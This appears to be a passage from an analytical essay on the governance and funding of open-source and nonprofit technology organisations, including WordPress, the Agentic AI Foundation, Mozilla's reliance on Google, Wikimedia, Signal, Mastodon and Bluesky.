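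WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg that October. In December a federal judge ordered them to restore WP Engine's access. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of WP Engine's claims and let others proceed. The next month the foundation, a charity, joined Automattic, its trademark licensee, in bringing counterclaims for trademark infringement.

Mullenweg's complaint had some merit, because WP Engine earned a great deal from WordPress and contributed far less work than Automattic. But a neutral foundation could have set the same contribution rule for every host, including Automattic. WordPress also depended on Automattic's labour. In January 2025 Automattic cut its staff's contributions from several thousand hours a week to about 45, and did not raise them again until May.

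The software remains under the GPL, and anyone may fork it. The foundation failed in its other purpose, keeping the name independent. The licence to Automattic dates from the foundation's first year, so the foundation did not drift into this position. Its founder controlled both the foundation and the company from the start, so "capture" is also a poor description.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

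In December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) to look after shared software for AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. It began with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The payments company Block contributed goose, an agent that anyone can run and modify. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

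The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000 a year, or $370,000 if they do not already belong to the Linux Foundation. Each gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board and direct input on strategy and new projects. All eight Platinum places are taken. NinjaTech AI, a member company, names the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect shared representatives, while Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size. Universities, charities and governments can join free as associates but have no vote.

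At list prices, the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million a year. In February 2026 the foundation announced 18 new Gold members, whose fees come to $3.6 million (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Together, the new Gold members pay more than the Platinum members but have less say. Each Platinum member pays less than 6% of the total from these 26 companies, so losing one would not threaten the foundation.

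The board appoints the technical committee, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so company representatives choose the people who advise on the technology. David Nalley, an executive at Amazon Web Services, chairs the board, according to DataCenterNews' *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (2026). He was previously president of Apache.

The existing code is open source, so control of the names and future versions matters more than control of that code. An AI company would gain an advantage if every agent had to follow a protocol that the company alone could change. One year is too short to tell whether the AAIF prevents this, but it has at least attracted companies that compete directly with each other. It had 146 members by February 2026, and 43 more were announced later.

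### When rivals check one another

The usual argument for this design, as NinjaTech AI puts it, is that "no single company controls the direction of foundational AI infrastructure". The reasoning is sound, within limits. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will not let any one of them turn a shared protocol to its own advantage. Each can vote, complain in public or leave with a copy of the code.

IBM helped to build Istio, a program that manages traffic between parts of a cloud application, and expected Google to give it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In 2020 Google instead gave the trademark to a new organisation it had set up, and IBM protested publicly. Google and its partners offered Istio to the foundation in 2022. IBM's objection was probably not the only reason, but Google had an interest in keeping partners that could take their work elsewhere.

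Rivals are much less useful as a check when they want the same thing. Members of the Linux Foundation had little reason to defend a seat for someone who might enforce the GPL against them. The AAIF's eight Platinum members could likewise agree on a security requirement that they can all afford but a small competitor cannot. The requirement might be entirely justified, but none of them would lose by it. The browser makers' joint control of HTML carries the same risk.

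The check also fails if only one company does the work. OpenStack had hundreds of corporate contributors, but most of its repositories had a dominant contributor at some stage, and a board vote cannot make other companies supply programmers. The check fails too if the foundation does not own the asset that matters. A board full of WP Engine's competitors and customers could not have reopened WordPress.org, because Mullenweg owned the site.

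Apache avoids the first of these problems better than the Linux Foundation, since its voters need not share their employers' interests. But its members often work for the companies that sponsor it, and it cannot pay for work on the Linux Foundation's scale. When software needs hundreds of millions of dollars, companies may insist on board seats in return for funding it. Limiting the number of seats per company helps in that case, and so would adding a few directors elected by users who pay nothing.

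## Mozilla and its income from Google, from 2003

Mozilla depends on one company far more than Apache does. Google has supplied the bulk of Mozilla's income in most years since 2005, and it also makes Chrome, the browser that took most of Firefox's users.

### From Netscape to a foundation

In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft then gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and Netscape lost the market within a few years. In 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code and started a project called Mozilla to develop it with volunteers. AOL bought Netscape soon afterwards and closed the browser division in 2003. That July, the project's leaders set up the Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, with the help of $2 million from AOL.

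The Foundation released Firefox in November 2004, when Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market and Microsoft had not released a major new version for three years. Mozilla (2025) said in a court brief that people downloaded Firefox over 100 million times within a year, and that it eventually reached 32% of desktop browsing in the United States. Microsoft resumed improving Internet Explorer, so Firefox also changed the market for people who never installed it.

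A charity that earns too much from ordinary business can lose its tax exemption, so in 2005 the Foundation moved Firefox into a taxable company, Mozilla Corporation, and kept all the shares and the trademarks. The Corporation pays the Foundation 2% of the related net revenue less some expenses to use the Firefox name. This fee was $6.1 million in 2014, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million from the Corporation and its other businesses, and $7.8 million from donations and grants.

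The Foundation has no voting members, and its board chooses its own new members. The board also appoints the Corporation's directors, because the Foundation is the Corporation's only shareholder. Google appoints nobody to either board.

The Foundation's stated purpose is to improve and protect the internet as a public resource. The 2007 Manifesto expanded this into ten principles, but it is a declaration that users cannot enforce in court. The Foundation's directors can rewrite the Manifesto, but they have less freedom to change the charitable purpose because California law ties the assets to it.

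The directors could also sell the Corporation or the Firefox name, subject to California's rules on sales by charities. A buyer could not withdraw Firefox's existing code, which anyone may copy under the Mozilla Public License, a weaker copyleft license than the GPL.

### What Google pays for

Mozilla sells the position of default search engine in Firefox. Queries typed into the address bar go to Google unless the user has changed the settings. If the user clicks on an advertisement in the results, the advertiser pays Google, and Google passes a share to Mozilla, which records it as a royalty. At roughly 200 million monthly users, the royalties for 2023 come to about $2.50 per user. Neowin's *Senior Mozilla exec explains how Firefox dies without Google* (2025) notes that Mozilla keeps the exact terms confidential.

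When the arrangement began, Google had no browser and needed a way to reach people on Microsoft's operating system. It launched Chrome in 2008. Google earns more from a search in Chrome than from the same search in Firefox, because it does not have to pay an outside browser maker. Google therefore gains when a Firefox user moves to Chrome, but loses when Firefox sends its searches to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

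The searches Google gets as Firefox's default search engine can by themselves explain its payments to Mozilla. *Forget Apple, the biggest loser in the Google search ruling* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that Google pays Apple as much as $20 billion a year for the same kind of default, though Apple would survive without the money. Some of Mozilla's critics suspect that Google pays to keep a weak competitor alive so that it can show regulators it has competition, and that may be part of its thinking.

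The revenue and royalty figures below come from Mozilla's audited accounts. The browser shares are rounded estimates for desktop computers worldwide at the end of each year.

| Year | Total revenue | Royalties, nearly all from search | Royalties as share of revenue | Firefox's desktop share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $53 million | Most of it | Over half | About 10% |
| 2010 | $123 million | $121 million | 98% | About 30% |
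| 2014 | $330 million | $323 million | 98% | About 18% |
| 2017 | $562 million | $539 million | 96% | About 12% |
| 2022 | $593 million | $510 million | 86% | About 7% |
| 2023 | $653 million | $495 million | 76% | About 7% |

Firefox's share looks even lower when phones are included. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts it between 2.5% and 6% of all browsing, depending on how it is measured.

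Google's share of Mozilla's revenue is slightly smaller than the share in the royalty column, because other search companies pay Mozilla too. In 2013 and 2014 about 90% of royalties came from Mozilla's main search contracts.

Royalties fell from 86% of Mozilla's income to 76% in 2023, mostly because of returns on its investments. Leaving out investment returns and gifts, their share rose from 87% to 88%, so Mozilla's business was no less dependent on search. Royalties fell that year, but income from subscriptions and advertising fell faster, from $75.7 million to $64.8 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) pointed out that the business meant to replace Google's money had also shrunk. For 2024 Mozilla reported $658.5 million in income related to Firefox, a category wider than search.

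Mozilla has had more success at saving. Its net assets grew from $255 million at the end of 2013 to $1.34 billion ten years later. Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance* puts its reserves at about $1.4 billion and its planned spending for 2026 at about $650 million. If all royalties stopped and other income stayed at the 2023 level of $158 million, Mozilla would be short by $492 million a year. Its reserves would last almost three years, compared with nine months for the hypothetical nonprofit that gets 85% of its income from one payer.

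The $1.4 billion in reserves could not permanently replace Google's payments, however. As an endowment paying out 4% or 5% a year, they would provide $56 million to $70 million, about a tenth of what Mozilla plans to spend. Even at the $213 million Mozilla spent on software development in 2014, the reserves would last less than seven years, although a reader of OSNews claimed that Mozilla's cash could pay its developers for more than 20.

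### The Yahoo contract, 2014 to 2017

Mozilla has tried relying on a company other than Google for income. In November 2014 it let its Google contract expire and made Yahoo the default search engine for American users. Mozilla still thought Google's results were the best, but it wanted to encourage competition in search. The Yahoo contract ran to December 2019. Mozilla insisted on a guaranteed minimum payment, which press reports later put at $375 million a year.

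Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in 2025 that users complained about the switch to Yahoo and many changed their search engine back. Searches fell, and some people eventually left Firefox. After Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the contract early and returned to Google. Yahoo's new owner and Mozilla sued each other, and the settlement brought Mozilla about $338 million in 2019.

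Mozilla gained financially by switching from Google to Yahoo. Its royalties rose by two-thirds between 2014 and 2017, and it then received a large settlement over the Yahoo contract, which Mozilla itself had ended. These gains were possible because Yahoo had guaranteed its payments and so bore the loss when people searched less. A company that saw this happen is unlikely to offer such terms again.

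Mozilla concluded internally that the switch to Yahoo had "harmed Firefox". Yahoo may well have driven some users away, but the market figures offer only weak evidence of harm. Firefox lost roughly an eighth of its remaining desktop share each year between 2010 and 2014. The annual loss was about the same under Yahoo and slightly smaller in the five years after Google's return.

A later experiment offers better evidence about search engines. In 2021 and 2022 Mozilla changed the default from Google to Bing for a sample of users and watched what they did:

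- 35.5% changed the setting again, and 26% of the whole sample went back to Google.
- 64.5% kept Bing, but this group contributed a much smaller part of the searches and clicks on advertisements.
- Of the people who abandoned Bing, 65% did so within a day.

Mozilla takes this as proof that its users prefer Google, and the people who search the most evidently do. But almost two-thirds of the sample accepted a search engine they had not chosen. This is why defaults are worth paying for, and why the US government objects to Google buying so many of them.

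Mozilla also has fewer alternatives to Google than it once had. A Yahoo executive testified that the company's search technology was "antiquated", which leaves Microsoft as the only obvious large bidder. Mozilla expects Microsoft would pay less if it no longer had to outbid Google.

### Job cuts and executive pay

In August 2020 Mozilla Corporation cut about 250 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and blamed the pandemic's effect on its income. The cuts included the team behind Servo, an experimental browser engine. Mitchell Baker, who led the Corporation and chaired the Foundation, earned $6.9 million in 2022, more than twice her pay in 2020. Baker had argued that comparable jobs elsewhere paid several times as much as hers. Critics replied that a charity's subsidiary should not pay its chief executive so much while its main product loses users. This is close to what Michels would predict of a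 self-perpetuating board, although Baker stepped down as chief executive in February 2024 and left both boards a year later.

In November 2024 the Foundation dismissed 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes teams. Its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff that advocacy would remain central but would become part of all the Foundation's work. Former supporters doubted that this could replace full-time campaigners, who had organised petitions and research targeting large technology companies. The Corporation kept its policy staff, but they lobby for a company with a browser to protect, and the Foundation's campaigners had been freer to choose their subjects.

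### Advertising and the 2025 terms of use

Mozilla has tried to build an advertising business to replace some of the money it gets from Google. In 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures the results of advertising campaigns without passing data about individuals to advertising platforms. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wrote that this kind of advertising would bring in money in the near term, while open-source AI would keep Mozilla's products relevant later. Mozilla also argues that because most websites depend on advertising, offering a less intrusive version would protect more people than refusing to take part.

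The OSNews writer who reported Surman's plan thought it impossible to make a good browser while earning money from online advertisements. The concern is that Mozilla would start to protect its advertising income from its own users, many of whom install software to block advertisements. Weisbrod saw this danger in commercial income, and it would remain even if Mozilla lost Google's money.

Mozilla gave critics some grounds for suspicion in July 2024, when it added a system for counting sales that follow from an advertisement and switched it on without asking users. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to a regulator. Mozilla replied that it had run only a limited test and that the system could not identify anyone, but admitted that it should have consulted more people.

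A larger dispute followed in February 2025, when Mozilla introduced terms of use for Firefox. One clause gave Mozilla a worldwide licence to use whatever people typed or uploaded through the browser. Mozilla also deleted its website's statement that it had never sold users' data and never would. Many users concluded that it planned to sell their data or train AI on it.

Within days, Mozilla rewrote the clause to say that it gained no ownership of anyone's content and needed the rights only to operate Firefox. It said it had removed the promise because some laws define the sale of data so broadly that sharing combined or anonymised data with advertising partners could count. That explanation is plausible, and Mozilla had been sharing such data before it changed the wording. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Mozilla's conduct suddenly changed, but it did show users that the old promise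 had oversimplified Mozilla's business.

### The turn to AI

In December 2025 the Corporation's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, said Firefox would become "a modern AI browser". Many users objected, and in February 2026 Mozilla added a single switch that turns off all of Firefox's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo also estimated that blocking ad blockers could bring in another $150 million a year, but said this would be off-mission.

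Mozilla plans to spend about 80% of its 2026 budget on core products such as Firefox and its email program Thunderbird, and about 20%, or roughly $130 million, on AI. The AI money pays for new products, grants and investments in other companies. Mozilla says that a few large companies now control every layer of AI, as Microsoft once controlled the browser, and that it can help smaller organisations build open alternatives.

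Critics think the money would do more good in Firefox. One OSNews reader offered to donate to Firefox and Thunderbird but feared the gift would go to "some 'AI' initiative". The objection is fair, since Mozilla has a poor record outside the browser. It launched a phone operating system, Firefox OS, in 2013 and soon abandoned it. But staying out of AI is also risky, because Mozilla earns nothing from Google when its users ask a chatbot instead of searching. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that tens of millions of people already used chatbots for questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

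### The search antitrust case

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the exclusive default search engine. The contracts included Google's deal with Mozilla, which had kept Mozilla independent of Microsoft. Because of these contracts, competing search engines could not attract enough queries to improve their results.

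The government then asked the court to bar Google for ten years from paying to be the default search engine. Muhlheim testified that the ban would be an "existential threat". Mozilla told the court that it would lose about 85% of its American revenue and might have to give up Gecko, the browser engine that turns a page's code into text and images in Firefox. Apple and Google own the only other major engines, and Microsoft now builds its browser on Google's.

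Mozilla supported neither side in the case and asked for an exemption for browser makers that sell no devices or operating systems. It pointed out in *The future of the web depends on getting this right* that these browsers accounted for only 2.3% of the American searches covered by Google's contracts. The government's own expert had calculated that banning payments to them would move 0.6% of Google's market share to other search engines.

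These figures are Mozilla's strongest argument. After the 2024 ruling, Mozilla also spent five months estimating what would happen if it replaced Google with Bing. Its forecast of losses is harder to judge, because the public copy of its brief leaves out the size of the expected fall and Mozilla had an obvious interest in the answer. But the judge had already written that Firefox depended on Google's payments "for its very survival", and according to Mozilla, the government never challenged the analysis.

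On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to ban the payments, writing that the harm to distributors and consumers would be substantial and in some cases "crippling". TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) explains that he thought browser makers might keep Google as the default even without payment, leaving Google with both the searches and the money. For six years, however, Google may not sign exclusive contracts or make its payments depend on keeping the default for more than a year. Mozilla can therefore reconsider its default every year, but its future income is less certain.

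Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes the judge as saying he is "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if his other remedies fail to restore competition.

Critics of the ruling thought the judge had left the central problem in place. *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* quotes Tara Pincock of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, who argued that the monopoly would survive if Google could "keep writing the same checks that built it". MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's position that Mozilla and Apple "sensibly chose" the best search engine. But if users would choose Google anyway, Google has less reason to spend billions on defaults. Google wants to be free to buy defaults from everyone, while Mozilla would be satisfied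 with an exemption for small browsers, even if Apple lost its $20 billion.

Both sides appealed. In August 2026 Mozilla warned the appeals court that a ban could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", MediaPost reported in *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). The government still wants the ban. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in October, the US Department of Justice argues that Mehta should have decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition before weighing the harm to others. The government and Google have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

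### Has Mozilla's purpose drifted?

Mozilla still does most of what it set out to do in 2003. It publishes a free, open-source browser, maintains its own browser engine and helps write web standards, though it compromised on copy protection when it added Encrypted Media Extensions to Firefox. It also developed Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws, and helped found Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections.

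If Pfeffer and Salancik are right, Mozilla should have become gentler towards Google as the payments continued. The record is mixed. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many tracking tools by default, including some that serve Google's advertising business, and Apple said Mozilla's policy inspired its own. Firefox also still supports powerful ad blockers that Chrome no longer allows. Mozilla has publicly criticised YouTube's recommendations and the privacy labels in Google's app store. But it still depends on Google for search and has not made a more private search engine the default. Firefox also has so few users that its tracking protection costs Google little.

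The closure of the advocacy team and the growth of the advertising business are the best evidence that Mozilla has drifted from its mission. Closing the team reduced work that had been part of the Foundation's mission for years. Advertising has not yet changed Firefox enough to count as a departure from its purpose, and Mozilla has so far declined to block ad blockers, which would be the most profitable step. Google has not captured Mozilla, because its only power over the board is that it could stop paying.

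### The loss of influence

Mozilla's ability to serve its purpose has declined far more than its commitment to it. Firefox's share of desktop browsing fell from about 30% in 2010 to about 7% in 2023. It lost users to Chrome, which was fast and which Google promoted on the most visited page on the web. Then people moved to phones, which came with Apple's or Google's browser already installed. For years Apple also required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, so Mozilla could not use its own engine in Firefox there.

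Google's payments did not prevent this decline, and they may have made it easier to bear. Mozilla's revenue was about five times as high in 2022 as in 2010, although its desktop share had fallen by three-quarters. A company that depended on sales to its users would have lost revenue much sooner. But Mozilla needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year to keep Gecko working, and no other source has come close to providing that. In 2023, the Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants, less than 2% of the royalties.

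Mozilla has more influence over web standards than its market share suggests. It holds one of four seats on the group that settles disputes over HTML, and its browser engine, Gecko, also powers the Tor Browser, which people use to avoid surveillance and censorship. Without Gecko, Apple and Google would control all the major engines. But Mozilla's vote matters only while websites work in Firefox. As Firefox's share falls, developers have less reason to test their pages in it, and sites that stop working properly give the remaining users more reason to leave.

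## Organisations paid for by readers, donors or one patron, from 2003

Mozilla got most of its money from a competitor. The Wikimedia Foundation, Signal and Mastodon have relied mainly on readers, donors and, in Signal's case, one wealthy founder. Bluesky, a social network with similar aims to Mastodon, raised venture capital.

### Wikipedia and its readers

Jimmy Wales founded the Wikimedia Foundation in 2003, two years after Wikipedia began, as a charity to own the encyclopedia's name and servers. Its mission is to help people collect educational material "under a free license or in the public domain" and to spread it worldwide. The trustees can amend the bylaws that contain this mission, but they cannot take back the articles, because volunteers own the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone on copyleft terms. The trustees could sell the name and the web address, subject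 to charity law, but anyone could still copy the contents.

In February 2002, before the Foundation existed, contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia used that right to copy its articles to a new site, Enciclopedia Libre, because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. The Spanish Wikipedia took years to catch up with the fork. Wikipedia has never carried advertising. A fork would be harder now because it would have to draw editors and readers away from one of the most visited websites in the world.

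The Wikimedia Foundation gets most of its money from small gifts by individuals, according to its *Key reports*. It asks readers to give through banners on Wikipedia, and the average gift is around $11. Revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $208 million. Net assets grew by $25 million to $296.6 million, according to a Wikimedia Foundation tax filing (2026). These figures imply spending of roughly $183 million, so the net assets would last about 19 months if all income stopped.

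The Foundation also created an endowment in 2016, which is now a separate charity with its own audit. *Highlights from the fiscal year 2023–2024 Wikimedia Foundation and Wikimedia Endowment audit* (Lappen, 2024) covers both audits. The endowment had passed $140 million by 2024. If it paid out 4% or 5% a year, it would provide $5.6 million to $7 million, less than 4% of the Foundation's spending.

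Bylaws that Wikimedia adopted in 2020 allow up to 16 trustees. Volunteers and local Wikimedia groups choose eight, the board picks seven, and Wales has a founder's seat. The board also decides who may stand for election. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that the board removed two candidates, Ravan Al-Taie and Lane Rasberry, before voting opened in 2025. Volunteers criticised the unprecedented decision, and one trustee suspended most of her activities until the end of the year. The board therefore has substantial control over its own membership, though less than Mozilla's board has.

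### Selling Wikipedia's data to AI companies

In 2021 the Foundation launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that reuse Wikipedia on a large scale. Customers get fast, reliable feeds in a format that suits their software. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. The Foundation did not disclose the financial terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*.

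Wikimedia Enterprise reported that the service earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025 and cost $4.4 million. Its revenue had more than doubled in a year but was only 4% of the Foundation's total, so no single customer can have provided more than that share through the service.

The main safeguard is that the articles remain free to download, so customers buy convenience and get no exclusive rights. They have no say over articles and no seats on the board. The Foundation has also limited planned commercial income to 30% of its revenue. That limit is generous, since at current revenue it would be about $62 million, more than twice the Foundation's latest surplus.

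AI companies may affect Wikimedia more by reducing its donations than by paying it. People who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot don't see the banners asking for money. A 2% fall in the Foundation's other revenue would cancel out the paid service's $3.9 million surplus.

Wikimedia has kept its mission. Its articles are still free to copy, and companies much larger than it is depend on them.

### Signal and Brian Acton

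Signal is a free messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Its main patron, Brian Acton, co-founded WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014. He left WhatsApp over disagreements about customer data and targeted advertising. In February 2018 he put $50 million into starting the Signal Foundation, a charity that aims to protect free expression and enable secure communication through open-source technology.

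Much of Acton's support is an interest-free loan. The foundation owed $105.0 million at the end of 2018, nearly all of it to him, according to ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*. A participant in the forum thread *Where is this thread supposed to be going?* put the loan's term at 50 years, which would make it due in 2068.

The accounts for 2024 list only $33.8 million in loans from insiders, along with $876,064 in interest, probably because accountants record a distant, interest-free debt at its present value and add notional interest each year. The 2024 interest was 2.66% of the opening balance. At that rate, $33.8 million would grow to about $105 million by early 2068, so Signal probably still owes the full amount and has not started paying interest.

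Signal's costs in 2024 come from a copy of its tax filing on Siviq, a site about nonprofit finances.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $19.6 million | 51% |
| Web hosting and registration | $11.6 million | 30% |
| Legal, accounting and other outside services | $2.5 million | 7% |
| Depreciation | $1.3 million | 3% |
| Information technology | $0.9 million | 2% |
| Interest, probably notional | $0.9 million | 2% |
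| Travel | $0.7 million | 2% |
| Advertising, insurance, offices and other | $0.5 million | 1% |
| Total | $38.0 million | |

Signal paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft $5.7 million for cloud hosting. It runs on these companies' computers, though it does not depend on them for funding. It paid another $4.1 million to two firms that verify users' phone numbers.

Signal's revenue fell from $35.8 million in 2023 to $29.4 million in 2024, leaving a loss of $8.6 million. Donations supplied 74% of revenue and licensing fees 22%. Signal's filing does not identify who paid the fees, so the largest payer's exact share is unknown. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, uses Signal's encryption protocol, but the filing does not show whether Meta pays for it.

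Signal's donations come from many people. Its tax form includes a test for dependence on large donors, and the figures imply that no private donor gave more than about $2.5 million, or 2.5% of Signal's total support, between 2020 and 2024, excluding gifts through other public charities. The largest grant listed in Grantable's *Signal Technology Foundation* is $2.0 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021.

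Under the bylaws, Acton is the charity's only member. He alone elects directors, and he can remove them. He also votes on any merger, dissolution, change to the bylaws or sale of the charity's main assets. Charity law limits what he could do with the assets, and he takes no salary. One advantage of his control is that nobody can take over the board by gathering votes or threatening to withdraw a donation. But users rely on one man's judgment, and the filing does not name a successor.

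Signal also needs more money. It ended 2024 with about $27 million in cash and investments. It was losing about $6.5 million a year, excluding depreciation and notional interest, so its savings would last around four years without a new loan or higher income. In 2025 it introduced its first paid feature, extra storage for backups.

Signal has kept its mission so far. It carries no advertising and publishes its code under the AGPL. Its users would find it harder to leave for a fork than Wikipedia's volunteers would, because a fork could copy the code but would need permission to exchange messages with people on Signal's servers.

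### Mastodon's donors and Bluesky's investors

Mastodon and Bluesky both try to make it easier for users to leave. Eugen Rochko released Mastodon in 2016 as free software that anyone can use to run a social network. People on different servers can follow each other through ActivityPub, a W3C standard. Bluesky began in 2019 as a Twitter project to develop an open protocol for social media, and later became an independent public benefit corporation.

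Rochko owned Mastodon's German company, which lost its charitable status in 2024. That April he set up a US charity with its own board (Rochko, 2024, *Mastodon forms new U.S. non-profit*). In January 2025 Mastodon promised that no one person would own or control it (Preston, *Mastodon's CEO and creator is handing control to a new nonprofit organization*). Rochko stepped down as chief executive that November. He received €1 million for the trademark, other assets and ten years of work at below-market pay, according to Mastodon's *The Future is Ours to Build* (2025).

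The US charity is to hold the trademark until Mastodon forms a new nonprofit in Belgium. According to Mastodon's *Administrative updates* (2026), the German company, now legally a for-profit, still ran daily operations and appointed a second managing director in January 2026. The charity's board includes Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, according to It's FOSS's *After Nearly 10 Years of Building Mastodon*. Mastodon was still working out how users would take part in its governance.

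Mastodon depends heavily on one patron. By November 2025 it had disclosed about €2.9 million in recent gifts, of which €2.2 million, or 77%, came from the programmer Jeff Atwood and his family. Small donors gave €337,000 in a year. The €2.9 million excludes two gifts of undisclosed size. The family's money did not give Atwood control, but Mastodon cannot count on receiving as much again.

Bluesky has had far more money. It raised $8 million in 2023, $15 million in 2024 and $100 million in April 2025, the last from investors led by Bain Capital Crypto. Bluesky (2026) disclosed that round in March 2026. The same month, Jay Graber moved from chief executive to a new role, and Toni Schneider, a former head of Automattic, temporarily replaced her. Schneider was also a partner at True Ventures, one of Bluesky's investors, according to GeekWire's *Bluesky discloses $100M Series B round raised last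 year* (2026). Bluesky made the appointment permanent in July, according to Moon's *Bluesky has an official CEO again* (2026).

| | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 10 million accounts and under 1 million active in a month (2025) | 44.8 million accounts (June 2026), 2.7 million active in a week (November 2026) |
| Money raised | About €2.9 million in disclosed recent gifts | $123 million from investors and $13 million from Twitter |
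| Largest source | Atwood family, 77% of those gifts | The 2025 round, 81% of investors' money |
| Who controls the board | No vote for users; new nonprofit still to come | Shareholders elect directors |
| Can the owner sell the main asset? | The name, subject to charity law | The whole company, if shareholders agree |

Everything-PR's *Bluesky the decentralized social platform at 44 million users* lists four directors: Graber, Jeremie Miller, Mike Masnick and Kinjal Shah. Shah works for Blockchain Capital, which led the 2024 round. Growth has stalled, according to Dina's *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls* (2026), so investors may now press harder for income. In October 2026 Bluesky was planning payment tools to earn revenue beyond advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads* (2026).

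### Can people leave Bluesky?

Users can leave Bluesky and take their accounts with them, which is meant to protect it against its own investors. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which divides a social network into separate parts. A personal data server stores someone's posts and list of follows. Relays collect updates from all the servers, and apps such as Bluesky turn them into a feed. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) argues that if the company became an adversary, users could move to new servers and carry on in a copy of the app.

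Moving an account is already practical for a determined user. In *Migrating from Bluesky to Eurosky*, Turner describes transferring an account to a European host in about 20 minutes, after another tool had failed. He could keep using the Bluesky app. Mastodon users can also change servers and keep their followers, but their old posts don't transfer.

Few people have moved, though. By September 2026 only 21,853 accounts, about one in 2,000 of Bluesky's users, had left Bluesky's servers for another host, according to Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*. New users seem more willing to start on an independent host. In one week of November, 4,357 accounts signed up with independent hosts, compared with 138,076 new accounts in total, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026). More than a third of the 4,357 were Mastodon accounts connected through a bridge. Mastodon has a milder version of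 the same problem, since newcomers tend to join its largest server (*Straddling Two Platforms*, 2025).

*The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) points out that a personal server on Bluesky needs little storage, while a relay needs substantial computing power to collect posts from the whole network. Blacksky, a community founded by Black users, runs its own relay, servers and moderation, so a small organisation can run these parts independently. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped write Mastodon's protocol, argued in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* that Bluesky was not meaningfully decentralised but might offer a "credible exit".

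The identity directory is the hardest part to replace, because it records which server holds each account. Bluesky still runs it. The Public Ledger of Credentials Organization's *First steps of the PLC organization* (2026) reports that an independent Swiss association was formed in September 2026 to take it over. One of the association's five board members works for Bluesky and another is a very small investor in it. Richard Barnes, who voted to sell .org when he was a trustee of the Internet Society, is also on the board. Bluesky has paid for the work so far, and the association has not yet received the directory.

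Whoever runs the directory cannot forge a change to an account, because each change needs a signature from the account's cryptographic key. But Bluesky holds the keys of people who sign up through its app, unless they add their own. Those who have not added one would need the company's cooperation to leave, and nobody has tested whether users could leave under a hostile owner.

### Did low costs protect them?

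A sceptic could say that Wikipedia and Signal kept their missions only because they were cheap to run. The costs below are rough, because the organisations count users differently. Think Insights' *Signal's Nonprofit Privacy Model* gives no more exact figure for Signal's users than "tens of millions", so the table uses an assumed 50 million. OpenAI's spending is estimated from press reports of its revenue and losses.

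| Organisation | Yearly spending | Users | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, 2024–25 | $183 million | About 1.5 billion devices a month | $0.12 |
| Signal, 2024 | $38 million | 50 million, assumed | $0.76 |
| Mozilla, 2026 plan | $650 million | 200 million a month | $3.25 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | 800 million a week | Over $25 |

Wikimedia's cost looks even smaller per page view, at about a tenth of a cent. Readers view its articles nearly 15 billion times a month, according to *Wikimedia Foundation secures AI data deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and more* (Çıtak, 2026).

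If 2% of users had to cover all the costs, each would need to give $6 a year to Wikimedia, $38 to Signal, about $160 to Mozilla and at least $1,250 to OpenAI. Many people would pay the first two amounts, but few would give $160 for a browser when others are free. A frontier AI lab could not fund itself with gifts of $1,250 from 16 million people.

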